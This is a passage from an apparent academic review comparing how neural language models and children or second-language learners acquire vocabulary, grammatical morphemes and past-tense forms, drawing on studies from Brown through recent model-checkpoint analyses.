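Chang and Bergen made the first large comparison of this kind, covering 611 checklist words and four models trained on books and Wikipedia. GPT-2 and an LSTM predicted each word from the words before it, while BERT and a bidirectional LSTM also used the words after it. The table shows how each of five properties of a word affected when the models and American children learned it, with the others held constant.

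| Property of the word | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Later, except in the one-way LSTM | Later |
| Has more letters | Earlier | Later |
| More concrete | No clear effect | Earlier |
| Word class | Adjectives and verbs before nouns and function words in GPT-2 and the one-way LSTM; no clear effect in the others | Nouns first, function words last |
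| Variation explained by all five | 92–95% | 43% |

Word frequency alone explained at least 91% of the variation in when the models learned words, and about 1% in children. The figure for children understates the effect of frequency. *It's All in the Interaction* explains that frequent words also tend to be harder to picture, which hides the benefit of hearing them often until researchers control for it. Even so, the first words differed greatly. All four models learned "the", "of", "that" and "was" among their earliest words. Children started with words such as "mommy", "ball", "hi" and "woof", and learned "if" late although they hear it often.

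Differences in input could explain some of the gap. Sentences in the models' training text averaged 15 tokens, compared with 4.5 in transcripts of speech to children, and word frequencies in the two sets of text correlated at only 0.78.

The measure also favours frequent words. A model that predicts from word frequency alone gives a word that makes up 1% of a text a surprisal of 6.6 bits. "For" is roughly that common in English, so such a model would pass the cut-off of 9.65 bits for it without using context. Chang and Bergen found that early in training, when models predict mainly from word frequency, the surprisal of a rare word such as "lollipop" can even rise above the level for random guessing.

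### Other ways to measure a model's vocabulary

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, object that Chang and Bergen tested words only where they belong, since knowing a word also involves knowing where it does not fit. They compared nine measures, which combine three sets of contexts (those where the word occurs, those where it does not, and both together) with three ways of judging the model's predictions. One of these ways compares the predictions with those of Llama 3.1, a much larger model. Because some measures rise and fall during training, they counted a word as learned when its score stopped changing much.

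The nine measures often gave different orders. Among GPT-2 models trained on about 600 million words, word frequency explained 61% of the variation in the order under Chang and Bergen's measure but only 1% under another. None of the orders was close to children's, so the mismatch is not just a product of Chang and Bergen's measure. Across all nine measures and three training texts, one of them entirely child-directed speech, no correlation with children's ages of acquisition exceeded 0.31 in either direction. A correlation that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The measure that matched children best also changed with the training text.

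### Whether a model's order adds to simpler predictors

The order in which a model learns words could correlate only weakly with children's order and still be useful if it captured something about words that frequency and concreteness miss. Feng and Frank (2026) tested this with small GPT-2 models in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They first predicted children's ages of acquisition from word frequency, concreteness and word class, then added a model's learning order as a predictor.

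They judged the result by AIC, a score that falls as predictions fit the data better but rises by 2 points for each extra predictor. They had decided in advance that only a drop of more than 2 would count as an improvement. AIC rose by 0.66, so the better fit did not make up for the extra predictor, although the interval of −2.91 to +1.51 means a small benefit is still possible. After accounting for the other three predictors, the model's order correlated with children's ages at −0.085. This explains less than 1% of the remaining variation, and the negative sign suggests that any remaining relationship runs in the wrong direction.

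For each of 20 children, they also trained models on transcripts from the child's own home and checked whether these models were better at separating the words the child said from those the child did not. The models had a small advantage, but word frequency alone did slightly better, and the advantage reversed once the researchers controlled for frequency.

Earlier work had been more encouraging. In *Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Portelance, Degen and Frank found that the surprisal of a finished LSTM trained on child-directed speech helped predict when children learn words. But a finished model's surprisal is a poor guide to when the model itself learned a word. In Chang and Bergen's models, the two correlated at only 0.22 to 0.46 after controlling for frequency. Finished models also did not improve predictions in *Baby Scale*, where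 Feng and colleagues replaced plain word frequency with a model's word probabilities.

### How learning speeds up with experience

Children and models may also differ in how much they gain from each additional word they hear or read. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, studied 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists from different ages, because a single checklist cannot show whether a child has learned steadily or started slowly and sped up.

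The analysis builds on a common picture of word learning in which each word is a bucket and each hearing adds a drop. The child learns the word when the bucket is full. In Frank's version, the chance that a child says a word depends on the child's age *t* in months:

log-odds = child's efficiency + κ × log(*t* / 18) − word's difficulty + constant

If κ is 1, a child learns the same amount from each hearing of a word. If κ is greater than 1, the child learns more from later hearings. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months. By 24 months, that chance rises to 13% with a κ of 1 and to 78% with a κ of 12.

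Average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, roughly what a child hears by age three, and measured how steeply the surprisal of 609 words fell. The median slope was 1.16. When Frank applied the same curve-fitting method to the children's data, the median slopes were between 6.3 and 10.2, still far above the models'.

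Repeated passes over the same text could have distorted the models' slopes, so Frank also trained 180 separate models, each on between 0.5 million and 24 million words. They showed no acceleration either. Each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the error that more text could still remove, regardless of the starting amount.

A steep slope can also arise without acceleration, however. Suppose a child always learned a word on exactly the fiftieth hearing, every hearing counted equally, and hearings came at random but at a steady average rate. Chance differences in the timing of the fiftieth hearing would alone produce a slope of about 11. A parent's yes-or-no answer can also make gradual learning look sudden, while surprisal reflects small improvements.

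Frank also presents evidence that children seem to need fewer hearings for words they learn later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after a few hearings at the zoo. The pattern held for nouns, verbs, descriptive words and function words. But the checklists contain words that young children commonly learn, so a rare word is more likely to be on them if children can learn it from few hearings.

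Acceleration is still plausible for other reasons. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* reports that children recognise words faster and more accurately as they get older, which would let them learn more from each sentence. They can also use words they already know to work out new ones. Frank's study does not test which of these causes the acceleration.

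### How far the results apply to grammar

Acceleration affects the speed of learning more directly than its order. In Frank's equation, a child with a high κ still tends to learn words in order of difficulty, so a difference in acceleration would not by itself make models learn grammar in a different order from children. Acceleration does make it harder to match children and models by amount of input, because a three-year-old may learn more from a million words than a one-year-old would.

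The findings on learning order apply most directly to the grammatical words that are also on Brown's list. Chang and Bergen's models learned "on", "a" and "the" among their first words, whereas children learn function words later on average than other classes of words. However, low surprisal is a much weaker test of learning than Brown's criterion of 90% correct use, which the early Pythia checkpoint that kept repeating "the" would have failed because it never used an article correctly.

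Agreement and sentence structure may differ from word learning. A child can see a ball, and hears "bye" when someone leaves, but nothing the child sees or does corresponds to the -s in "he sees". Children may therefore have to learn agreement largely from patterns in speech, which would make their situation more like a model's. Braginsky and colleagues found that different properties predict when children learn content words and function words, so results for nouns may not apply to grammar.

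Vocabulary also depends more on the particular input than grammar does. Feng and Frank trained models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. Words missing from a model's training text made up only 6% of the words tested but accounted for about 95% of this advantage. Scores on grammatical minimal pairs barely differed between homes, perhaps partly because the models had learned little grammar. Similar models in the study scored about 58%, not far above chance.

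Portelance and colleagues note, however, that vocabulary and grammar are highly correlated in children's early development, so whatever makes children's word learning unlike a model's could also influence their grammar. But the correlation is about how far a child has progressed in each, and it doesn't show which constructions the child learns first.

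## Second-language learners and models that learn a second language

People who learn English as a second language also acquire its grammatical morphemes in a partly regular order. This order matches Brown's order for children on several endings but differs on articles and "be", and it varies with the learner's first language. Researchers have trained models on another language before English, but nobody appears to have tested a language model's checkpoints against the second-language order.

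### The morpheme-order studies

Soon after Brown's research, Heidi Dulay and Marina Burt looked for a similar order in children learning English as a second language. *L1 Influence on the Acquisition Order of English Grammatical Morphemes* (Murakami and Alexopoulou, 2016) reports that the two researchers expected the order to depend on the child's first language. Their 1973 study of 151 children found the same order in all three groups it compared, and that order differed from Brown's. But all three groups spoke Spanish, so the study could not show whether the first language mattered.

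*Natural Sequences in Child Second Language Acquisition* (Dulay and Burt, 1974) compared 60 Spanish-speaking and 55 Chinese-speaking children, all aged six to eight, on 11 morphemes. The two groups' orders correlated highly, and three ways of scoring the children's speech gave about the same sequence. In the same year, Bailey, Madden and Krashen tested 73 adults, including both Spanish speakers and speakers of other languages.

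Like de Villiers and de Villiers, these researchers did not follow learners over time. They ranked the morphemes by how often learners supplied them in obligatory contexts, and assumed that a higher rate meant earlier acquisition.

*The “Natural Order” of Morpheme Acquisition* (Kwon, 2005) lists the resulting orders side by side. The table renumbers them for the eight morphemes that all three studies cover. For Brown's children, the two "be" rows use the forms that can contract, as in "It's cold". The last column shows how Stephen Krashen later grouped the morphemes.

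| Morpheme | Brown: first-language children | Dulay and Burt: second-language children | Bailey and colleagues: second-language adults | Krashen's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive -ing | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Plural -s | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Irregular past | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Possessive -'s | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Articles | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Third person -s | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| "Be" as main verb | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
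| "Be" as helping verb | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

On these eight morphemes, Dulay and Burt's order has a rank correlation of only 0.05 with Brown's. The adults' order correlates at 0.64 with Brown's and 0.71 with Dulay and Burt's. With so few morphemes, even 0.71 falls just short of statistical significance.

The three studies disagree only on where articles and "be" fall in the order. They all put the other five items in the same order: -ing, plural, irregular past, possessive, third person -s. An exact match on five items is unlikely to be chance. A model that learned these five in this order would match first- and second-language learners equally well.

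Regular past -ed may be another difference. Bailey and colleagues' order does not include it, but it comes after the possessive in Brown's order and before the irregular past in Dulay and Burt's. Kwon describes a study that suggests why. Kessler and Idar followed a Vietnamese mother and her four-year-old daughter as both learned English. The mother left out past endings but clearly meant the past, as in "Yesterday I buy shoes", while the daughter did not try to talk about the past. Young children may therefore acquire the past tense late because they are still developing a concept of time, which older learners already have.

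### Krashen's natural order hypothesis

Critics pointed out that a ranking looks the same whether two morphemes differ in accuracy by one percentage point or fifty. Krashen responded in 1977 by reviewing the existing studies and grouping morphemes with similar accuracy. His fourth group includes regular past -ed. The natural order hypothesis holds that all learners of English as a second language acquire its grammar in this broad order, regardless of their age, their first language or the order their teachers follow.

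Several studies supported it. *Adult Performance on the SLOPE Test* (1976) tested 66 adults on 20 structures and found that their order did not differ significantly from children's or between speakers of different first languages. Kwon also reports that Teresa Pica compared adults who learned only in class, only outside it, or in both settings, and found that the setting did not significantly change the order. However, Pica's learners all spoke Mexican Spanish, and finding no significant difference between two orders is weaker evidence than finding that they are the same.

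Linguists widely criticised Krashen's broader theory of language learning, although Karen Lichtman and Bill VanPatten argue that many of its ideas survive under other names. Textbooks came to present the natural order itself as an established finding.

### Factors that predict the order

Goldschneider and DeKeyser (2001) tried to explain the order in *Explaining the “Natural Order of L2 Morpheme Acquisition” in English*. They pooled speech data on 924 learners from 12 studies and tested five properties of each morpheme:

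- how easy it is to hear
- how complex its meaning is
- how regular its form is
- its syntactic category
- how frequent it is

Together, the five explained a very large part of the variation in the order.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the analysis covered only six morphemes. If each morpheme has one value for each property, a regression with five properties and a constant can usually fit any six averages exactly, whether or not the properties cause the order. The properties are still plausible causes, but six morphemes are too few to show how much each property matters.

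The list also suggests where models might differ from people. A model trained on text doesn't hear words, so endings that are hard to hear are no harder for it to detect. Written English also distinguishes the possessive and plural endings, which sound the same, because the possessive has an apostrophe and the plural usually does not.

### The influence of the first language

Luk and Shirai (2009) reviewed studies of Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish speakers. According to Murakami and Alexopoulou, Luk and Shirai found that Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers acquire the possessive earlier than the natural order predicts, and plural -s later. Japanese has a possessive particle, "no", but does not require a plural ending. The review covered only three morphemes and combined studies that used different criteria, some based on speech and some on writing.

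Murakami and Alexopoulou ran a more uniform test on 11,893 exam scripts, about four million words in total. The writers spoke seven first languages and took exams at five levels of difficulty. The researchers scored six morphemes with a measure that also penalises overuse:

score = correct uses / (obligatory contexts + uses where the morpheme does not belong)

Suppose a learner supplies plural -s in 9 of 10 obligatory contexts but also adds it to five nouns that should be singular. Brown's method gives 90%, while this one gives 9/15, or 60%. The table shows the order for Spanish and Japanese speakers at the middle exam level. Morphemes share a cell if their scores did not differ significantly.

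| Position | Natural order | Spanish speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plural -s, -ing | Plural -s, -ing | Past -ed, -ing |
| 2 | Articles | Articles | Plural -s |
| 3 | Past -ed, possessive, third person -s | Past -ed | Possessive, third person -s |
| 4 | – | Third person -s | Articles |
| 5 | – | Possessive | – |

Spanish speakers fit the natural order, but for Japanese speakers, articles came last and past -ed was in the top group. Spanish has articles and Japanese does not. Across all seven first languages, 81% of comparisons between exam levels among speakers of the same language showed a significant correlation, compared with 51% of comparisons between speakers of different languages.

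The second figure understates how similar the orders are, because with six morphemes a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and many similar orders fall short. If the orders were unrelated, only about 5% of comparisons would pass, rather than about half. Learners with different first languages therefore share part of the order, and the first language changes the rest.

Learners benefit more for some morphemes than for others when their first language has an obligatory equivalent. Murakami and Alexopoulou estimated that an equivalent multiplied the odds of correct use by about 3.2 for articles, 2.6 for -ing, 1.9 for plural -s, 1.3 for the possessive and 1.2 for third person -s. For articles, moving from the lowest exam level to the highest only doubled the odds. They suggest that the first language matters more for articles and -ing because these express distinctions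 that some languages do not make, while everyone already has the idea of "more than one" that plural -s expresses.

These results support Luk and Shirai's suggestion that the natural order is really the order in which Spanish speakers learn. An early sign of this is Kenji Hakuta's study of one Japanese-speaking child, which Kwon's survey includes. The child acquired plurals tenth and articles eleventh of 14 items, whereas Dulay and Burt had found that articles came first.

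Two acquisition orders can correlate highly even when one morpheme's rank differs a lot between them. Moving articles down four places in a list of 11 morphemes, for example, would still leave a correlation of 0.91. So the high correlation between the orders of Dulay and Burt's Chinese-speaking and Spanish-speaking children may not be the counterexample it seems to be, even though Chinese has no articles.

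The exam scripts also have limits. Candidates may pay more attention to grammar in an exam than in conversation, and many scores were already above 90% at the lower levels. Murakami and Alexopoulou also measured accuracy rather than the date of acquisition. They argue this matters little because the order within each language group barely changed from one exam level to the next.

### Processability Theory and first productive use

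Criteria that count a morpheme as acquired once accuracy passes a threshold work poorly for learners who never reach it. Murakami (2022), in *Effects of Availability Contingency and Formulaicity on the Accuracy of English*, notes that many adults never fully control the morphemes of a second language, even after decades of immersion. Richard Schmidt followed one fluent adult, "Wes", for five years, during which Wes acquired no new morphemes under a 90% criterion. The same problem arises for models whose scores level off below the threshold.

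Manfred Pienemann's Processability Theory, set out in *Language Processing and Second Language Development* (1998), instead uses emergence as its criterion for acquisition. A structure counts as acquired when the learner first uses it productively, meaning with varied words, even if most later attempts contain errors. A learner who says only "What's this?" may have memorised it as a single unit, while one who also says "Where is he?" and "Who are they?" can probably build such questions.

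According to the theory, learners can produce a structure only once they can hold in mind and match the grammatical information it requires. They first handle single words, then phrases, then whole sentences, and finally clauses inside other clauses. English questions illustrate the stages.

| Stage | Example | What the learner can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Here?" | Use single words and memorised phrases |
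| 2 | "You live here?" | Use basic word order with a questioning tone |
| 3 | "Where he is?" | Put a question word in front of an unchanged sentence |
| 4 | "Where is he?" | Move "be" in front of the subject |
| 5 | "Where does he live?" | Add a helping verb that agrees with the subject |
| 6 | "I wonder where he is." | Restore normal word order inside an embedded question |

The theory treats endings the same way. Past -ed belongs to stage 2, because the learner only has to mark one word. The plural in "two cats" requires a match between two words in one phrase, so it belongs to stage 3. Third person -s requires a match between the subject and the verb, which are in different phrases, so it belongs to stage 5.

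Krashen, by contrast, put -ed and third person -s in the same group. Each account could be right about what it measures, since learners may start using -ed early but use it unreliably for years. Processability Theory also limits first-language influence, holding that learners cannot transfer a structure until they can process it.

Pienemann's explanation for these stages does not obviously apply to a transformer. A transformer can use all the preceding words at once, and minimal-pair tests do not require it to plan a sentence. A similar order could still appear if models learn to use nearby words before distant ones, as the results of Michaelov and colleagues suggest. Matching the stages would therefore not show that a model has a human learner's processing limits.

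To apply the emergence criterion to a model, researchers would need to sample its output at each checkpoint and look for the first varied uses of a structure, because minimal pairs only test which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability.

### Models that learn English second

Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, came closest to reproducing the situation of a second-language learner. They trained small models on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese, then on English sentences from a collection for language learners. In every other pass through the English text, each sentence came with its translation. The models learned by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides.

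The researchers compared these models with others that had skipped the first stage. Learning French first raised average English accuracy on BLiMP by 5.3 points, German by 5.2, Japanese by 1.5 and Russian by 0.7. Oba and colleagues note that these gains roughly follow how easy English is thought to be for speakers of each language. On average, the gains were larger for word forms and syntax than for phenomena that involve meaning.

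Oba and colleagues also tested the models after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 passes through the English text. The shape of the learning curve varied across parts of grammar.

| Shape | BLiMP phenomena |
|---|---|
| Sharp rise near the end | Determiner–noun agreement, irregular forms, subject–verb agreement |
| Flat | Argument structure, control and raising, island effects |
| Bumpy | Agreement of words like "herself", ellipsis, negative polarity items, quantifiers |
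| Mixed | Questions and relative clauses with gaps, binding |

Scores on three of the four word-form phenomena rose sharply only near the end of training. This differs from the pattern reported in earlier studies, in which models learn word forms before more complex grammar.

These curves are weak evidence about order, because the models learned little English grammar. Their final averages ranged from 52.8% to 61.1%, not far above chance. Oba and colleagues respond that a score near 50% can still be progress if the model previously preferred the wrong sentences. They add that the models scored 0% or 100% on some individual test sets, which guessing would not produce. These scores show that the models had systematic preferences, but not that they had acquired the grammar. Large improvements tended to appear only after 50 to 100 passes, and the models were not tested between those two points,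 so skills that improved in that interval cannot be placed in order.

The final scores allow a rough comparison with the studies of human accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the three phenomena closest to English morphemes, and the brackets show how much learning the first language changed it.

| First language | Irregular forms | Determiner–noun agreement | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
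| French | 73.0% (+3.8) | 69.5% (+14.5) | 60.4% (+8.8) |
| German | 69.3% (−11.5) | 68.7% (+11.1) | 67.0% (+14.3) |
| Russian | 72.7% (+0.3) | 58.6% (+3.2) | 54.9% (+2.9) |
| Japanese | 70.5% (−3.3) | 65.8% (+5.0) | 53.0% (+1.1) |

All four models did best on irregular forms and worst on subject–verb agreement. Subtracting the changes in brackets gives the scores of models that had not learned another language first, which follow the same order. The first language therefore changed the size of the gaps but not the ranking, although the German model's gaps are too small to be reliable.

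People also find third person -s harder than plural -s and the irregular past. But plural -s comes before the irregular past in all three human studies above, whereas determiner–noun agreement, the nearest test of the plural, comes second in the models.

The first language also affected the models differently from people. In the exam scripts, third person -s was the morpheme least affected by the writer's first language, yet the models' gain in subject–verb agreement ranged from 1.1 points after learning Japanese to 14.3 after German. Grammar alone doesn't explain this range well, because Russian verbs also agree with their subjects, yet learning Russian added only 2.9 points. French and German share an alphabet and many words with English, which could have helped the models in ways unrelated to agreement.

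### Crosslinguistic influence and critical periods

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained more capable models, each with one of 15 first languages. Each GPT-2 model trained for 64,000 steps, with English starting at step 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000. Training on the first language continued alongside English so that the model would not forget it. English-only models trained for the same number of steps scored about 77% on BLiMP.

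The researchers compared each bilingual model with an English-only model on individual sentence pairs. Positive transfer is the share of pairs that only the bilingual model gets right, and negative transfer is the share that only the English-only model gets right. If a first language helps on 5% of pairs and hurts on another 5%, average accuracy stays the same, even though the order of acquisition may have changed.

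When English started late, negative transfer depended more on how much the first language's syntax differed from English syntax. The strength of the rank correlation rose from 0.37, which was not significant, to 0.74. Models that started English later also trained on less of it, since one that began at step 48,000 had only 16,000 steps left.

To separate these effects, the researchers trained other models on the same amounts of both languages, but with the languages mixed from the beginning. Both kinds of transfer fell, and negative transfer fell more. The order in which a model learns the languages therefore matters, as well as the amount of each.

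Issam and colleagues also rewrote seven languages in the Latin alphabet. They then placed a translation before each English test sentence, which makes the influence of the first language easier to measure. The shared alphabet increased positive transfer, which supports the suspicion that writing systems, not only grammar, helped Oba and colleagues' French and German models.

These results all average over BLiMP's constructions, so they do not show whether the first language changes the order in which a model acquires them. The models would be suitable for testing this, since they learn enough English for many constructions to have a meaningful emergence time.

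Research on critical periods examines whether a language becomes harder to learn after a certain age. Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) found that delaying a model's second language did not make it harder to learn. They could produce a human-like effect by making the model's parameters harder to change partway through training. These results concern how well a model learns a second language, and a late start could lower every score without changing the order in which the model acquires grammar. They also give a reason not to treat a model's later training as equivalent to adulthood, because an ordinary model does not lose the ability to learn merely by learning one language first.

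### Which human order a model should resemble

An ordinary English model starts training without any language, so first-language acquisition is the better comparison. Second-language learners also don't share a single order that the model could match. Spanish and Japanese speakers learn English grammar in different orders because of their first languages, and the model starts training with neither.

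The model still differs from a child in ways that could make parts of its order look like a second-language learner's. It is trained on adult text about past events from the first step, so its learning of past -ed should not be delayed by an undeveloped concept of time, as a toddler's can be. Articles are so frequent that the model predicts them early, and they come first in Dulay and Burt's order. But Dulay and Burt's Spanish-speaking children may have done well on articles because Spanish has them, in which case a model that learned articles first would match those children for a different reason.

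Articles, "be" and regular past -ed are the most informative morphemes to test because they come at different points in the first- and second-language orders, but BLiMP covers them poorly.

| Morpheme | Closest test in BLiMP | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Plural -s | "that chair" / "that chairs" | Close |
| Third person -s | "disgust" / "disgusts" after a given subject | Close |
| Irregular past | "broke" / "broken" | Partial: does not test "broke" against "break" |
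| "Be" as main or helping verb | Pairs that contrast singular and plural forms | Partial: does not test leaving "be" out |
| Articles | None that tests "the" against "a", or a missing article | None |
| Regular past -ed | None | None |
| Progressive -ing | None | None |
| Possessive -'s | None | None |

Only two of the morphemes, plural -s and third person -s, have a close counterpart in BLiMP, and first-language and second-language learners both acquire plural -s first. BLiMP scores therefore cannot show which of the two human orders a model follows.

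Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested Pythia and OLMo checkpoints on short items that cover some of what is missing, including verb tense, but the published averages don't show the order in which the models learn individual morphemes.

Researchers could test directly whether models show the strongest result from the human studies. They could train some models on Spanish and others on Japanese before English, then test all six of Murakami and Alexopoulou's morphemes at each checkpoint. If models resemble human learners, articles should come early after Spanish and last after Japanese, while past -ed should come earlier after Japanese than after Spanish. Writing Japanese in the Latin alphabet would reduce the effect of the script. Models trained only on English would show which parts of the order appear without earlier training on another language.

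## Evidence from errors: past tense and other temporary mistakes

Neural networks add -ed to irregular verbs, as children do when they say "goed". But few networks go through the child's full sequence of correct forms, then errors, then correct forms again. The first network to show this sequence did so only after its designers abruptly changed its training data.

Errors can distinguish learners that reach the same milestones by different routes. A learner that memorises the past tense of every verb and one that works out the rule of adding -ed could both reach 90% accuracy at the same time, but only the second would be likely to say "goed". Children do not hear "goed" from their parents, so a child who says it must have generalised from other verbs.

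A child may say "went" at first, later say "goed", and finally return to "went". Linguists call errors like "goed" overregularization. Researchers call the pattern U-shaped learning because accuracy falls and then recovers as the child gets older. It became central to the past-tense debate of the 1980s. Steven Pinker and others argued that people memorize irregular forms and use a separate rule for regular ones. David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued that a single network with no explicit rules could produce both, along with children's errors.

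### How often children say "goed"

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), by Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, analysed 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs from 83 children. The measure was:

overregularization rate = overregularized forms / (overregularized forms + correct irregular past forms)

The median rate of errors such as "goed" for "went" was only 2.5%. The study found no stage in which these errors replaced the correct forms, though textbooks often describe one. Errors began at about age two and continued at a low, roughly constant rate into the school years. A child with a 2.5% error rate would pass a 90% criterion throughout, so an acquisition order based on that criterion would not show these errors.

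*Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for individual children. Adam, Eve and Sarah are the children Brown studied, and Abe is the son of the psychologist Stan Kuczaj.

| Child | Past forms recorded | Overregularization rate | Rate in worst month | Correct forms before first error | Chance of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
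| Adam | 2,823 | 2% | 6% | 424 | 0.06% |
| Sarah | 2,057 | 3% | 12% | 253 | 0.04% |
| Eve | 326 | 7% | 21% | 8 | 54% |
| Abe | 2,187 | 23% | About 50% | Recordings began too late | – |

The last column tests whether children get worse. If a child's error rate *p* never changed, the chance that the first *n* forms would all be correct would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is tiny for Adam and Sarah, so their error rates must have risen, but Eve's eight correct forms could easily be luck.

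The measure leaves out bare verbs, as in "Yesterday I come", which are common in early speech. Adam's 424 correct forms therefore mean only that he almost always chose the right form when he marked the past tense at all, not that he had mastered it. Overregularization begins at about the time children stop leaving verbs bare. If bare verbs counted as errors, early accuracy would be much lower, and the U shape might disappear.

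The errors were also rare in a larger count. *Errors of multiple exponence in child English* (Hein, Driemel and colleagues, 2024) examined 103,590 past-tense forms and classed 1.71% as errors like "eated" and 0.37% as double-marked errors like "ated". Errors like "eated" peaked at about 2% between 30 and 40 months of age and had almost disappeared by 100 months.

### A general dip or a separate one for each verb

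Averages over all verbs can hide differences between verbs. Abe overregularized "come" 74% of the time and "say" 1%. He improved on "eat" with age, but on "win" he alternated between good and bad periods with no clear trend. Marcus and colleagues also found errors on the same verb years apart. Adam said "feeled" at two years eleven months and again at five years two months, so the low average error rate does not come from each verb going through one short, intense phase of errors.

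They propose that a known irregular form blocks the rule. A child who knows "went" says "goed" only when they fail to retrieve "went" in time. On this account, children and adults have the same system, but adults have heard each irregular form more often and retrieve it more reliably.

Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argues instead that "went" and "goed" compete for a while as equally acceptable forms, until the child has heard "went" often enough to reject "goed". Low recorded error rates do not rule this out, because researchers record very little of a child's speech, perhaps one-fiftieth in Adam's case. Suppose a child has to hear and use a form 200 times to settle on it, and the error rate falls steadily from 50% to zero over that period. The recordings would catch about four of those 200 uses, and only one would be an error. For a common verb, this period could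 last only a few weeks.

Common verbs also dominate the average error rate. In Abe's recordings, 40 of the 66 verbs appear fewer than ten times each, and 59% of their 152 combined forms are overregularized. "Say" alone accounts for 280 forms, with three errors, and pulls the average down. The high error rate on rarer verbs is hard to reconcile with a system in which errors are occasional slips, although Abe made far more errors than most children.

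The dispute affects what a model should reproduce. A model would match children better if it produced a long run of correct forms, followed by errors that were rare overall but more frequent on uncommon verbs. A deep drop in accuracy across all irregular verbs would match only the textbook account. Maratsos adds that two forms could compete in a system of rules as well as in a network, so even a perfect match would not settle the larger debate.

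### The 1986 network

Rumelhart and McClelland's network received the sounds of a verb's stem and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. As Marcus and colleagues describe, Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten passes through the ten most common verbs, only two of which were regular. They then added 410 more verbs, which made 80% of the total regular, and continued for another 190 passes. The network learned the first ten verbs, began to overregularize the irregular ones as soon as training included the new verbs, and then gradually recovered.

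The designers justified the change by assuming that children's vocabularies expand suddenly and fill with regular verbs. Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that children's vocabularies do not develop this way. The vocabulary spurt usually comes at about 18 months, more than a year before overregularization begins. In vocabulary lists for Adam, Eve and Sarah, about half of the verbs were regular before, during and after the onset of the errors. The 1992 study also found no link between overregularization and growth in the number or share of regular verbs in parents' speech, children's speech or children's vocabularies.

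The network also made errors that are rare in children. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, note that it often treated regular verbs as irregular, turning "ping" into "pang". It also produced blends such as "ated", which critics counted against it. Hein and colleagues' figures weaken that criticism, because children produced one error like "ated" for every four or five like "eated".

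### Networks with unchanging training data

Kirov and Cotterell tested whether a modern network would show a dip without any change in its data. They trained a recurrent network, which reads and writes a word one sound at a time, on most of a set of 4,039 English verbs. Each verb counted equally, and the training verbs stayed the same for all 100 passes. The network learned nearly every verb it was trained on and correctly inflected about 99% of regular verbs it had never seen.

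The network showed no general dip, but individual verbs switched between correct and incorrect forms before settling. Kirov and Cotterell compare this with the verb-by-verb changes that other researchers reported in children. For "cling", the network produced "clinged" at pass 5, "clung" at 11, "cling" at 13, "clinged" at 14 and "clung" at 18, then "clinged" once more before it settled on "clung".

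This is a weak match to children's development. The paper lists the histories of four verbs, and the first form listed for each is wrong, whereas the children Adam and Sarah began with hundreds of correct forms. Marcus and colleagues had already warned, when discussing earlier networks, that a series of coin flips will also go from right to wrong and back.

Kirov and Cotterell also report no blends like "ated" among the network's errors on unseen verbs. But a learner must know "ate" to produce "ated", so unseen verbs are a poor test for such errors.

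Most replies to Kirov and Cotterell concern invented verbs. People heard a verb such as "rife" and produced a past tense, and the researchers correlated the share who said "rifed" or "rofe" with the network's probabilities. The correlations were 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. In 2019, Maria Corkery and colleagues examined such networks more closely and found a weaker fit. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) gives their correlations as 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones.

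Critics also suspect that networks extend whichever pattern is most frequent, regular or not. This is hard to test in English, because about 95% of its verbs are regular. German plurals offer a better test because they follow several patterns. *How do we get there?* (Ma and Gao, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Kate McCurdy and colleagues in which recurrent networks overused the most frequent German plural on invented nouns and did not match German speakers.

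The performance of Ma and Gao's own transformers depended heavily on the share of regular verbs in training. When about 96% of the training verbs were regular, their basic model correctly inflected 97% of unseen regular verbs. Accuracy fell to 73% when each training pass contained equal numbers of regular and irregular verbs, which is close to the balance in the children's vocabularies. Each pass was also much smaller in this condition, so the balance may not explain the whole drop.

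Results in Spanish are similar. Some irregular verbs, such as "poner" ("to put"), use one stem in the "I" form of the present tense ("pongo") and throughout the present subjunctive, and another in forms such as "pones" ("you put"). *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared five model designs on this pattern, and none extended it to new verbs as people do.

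All these tests with invented words compare fully trained networks with people. They can show that a network generalises differently, but not whether its errors appeared and disappeared in the same order as a child's.

### Language models trained on running text

Past-tense networks have an easier task than children. They receive each stem with its correct past tense, and their task doesn't include working out whether a sentence needs the past tense. They therefore cannot reproduce the link between overregularization and the point at which children stop using bare verbs in sentences like "Yesterday I come". A language model learns from whole sentences, so it could in principle show both developments.

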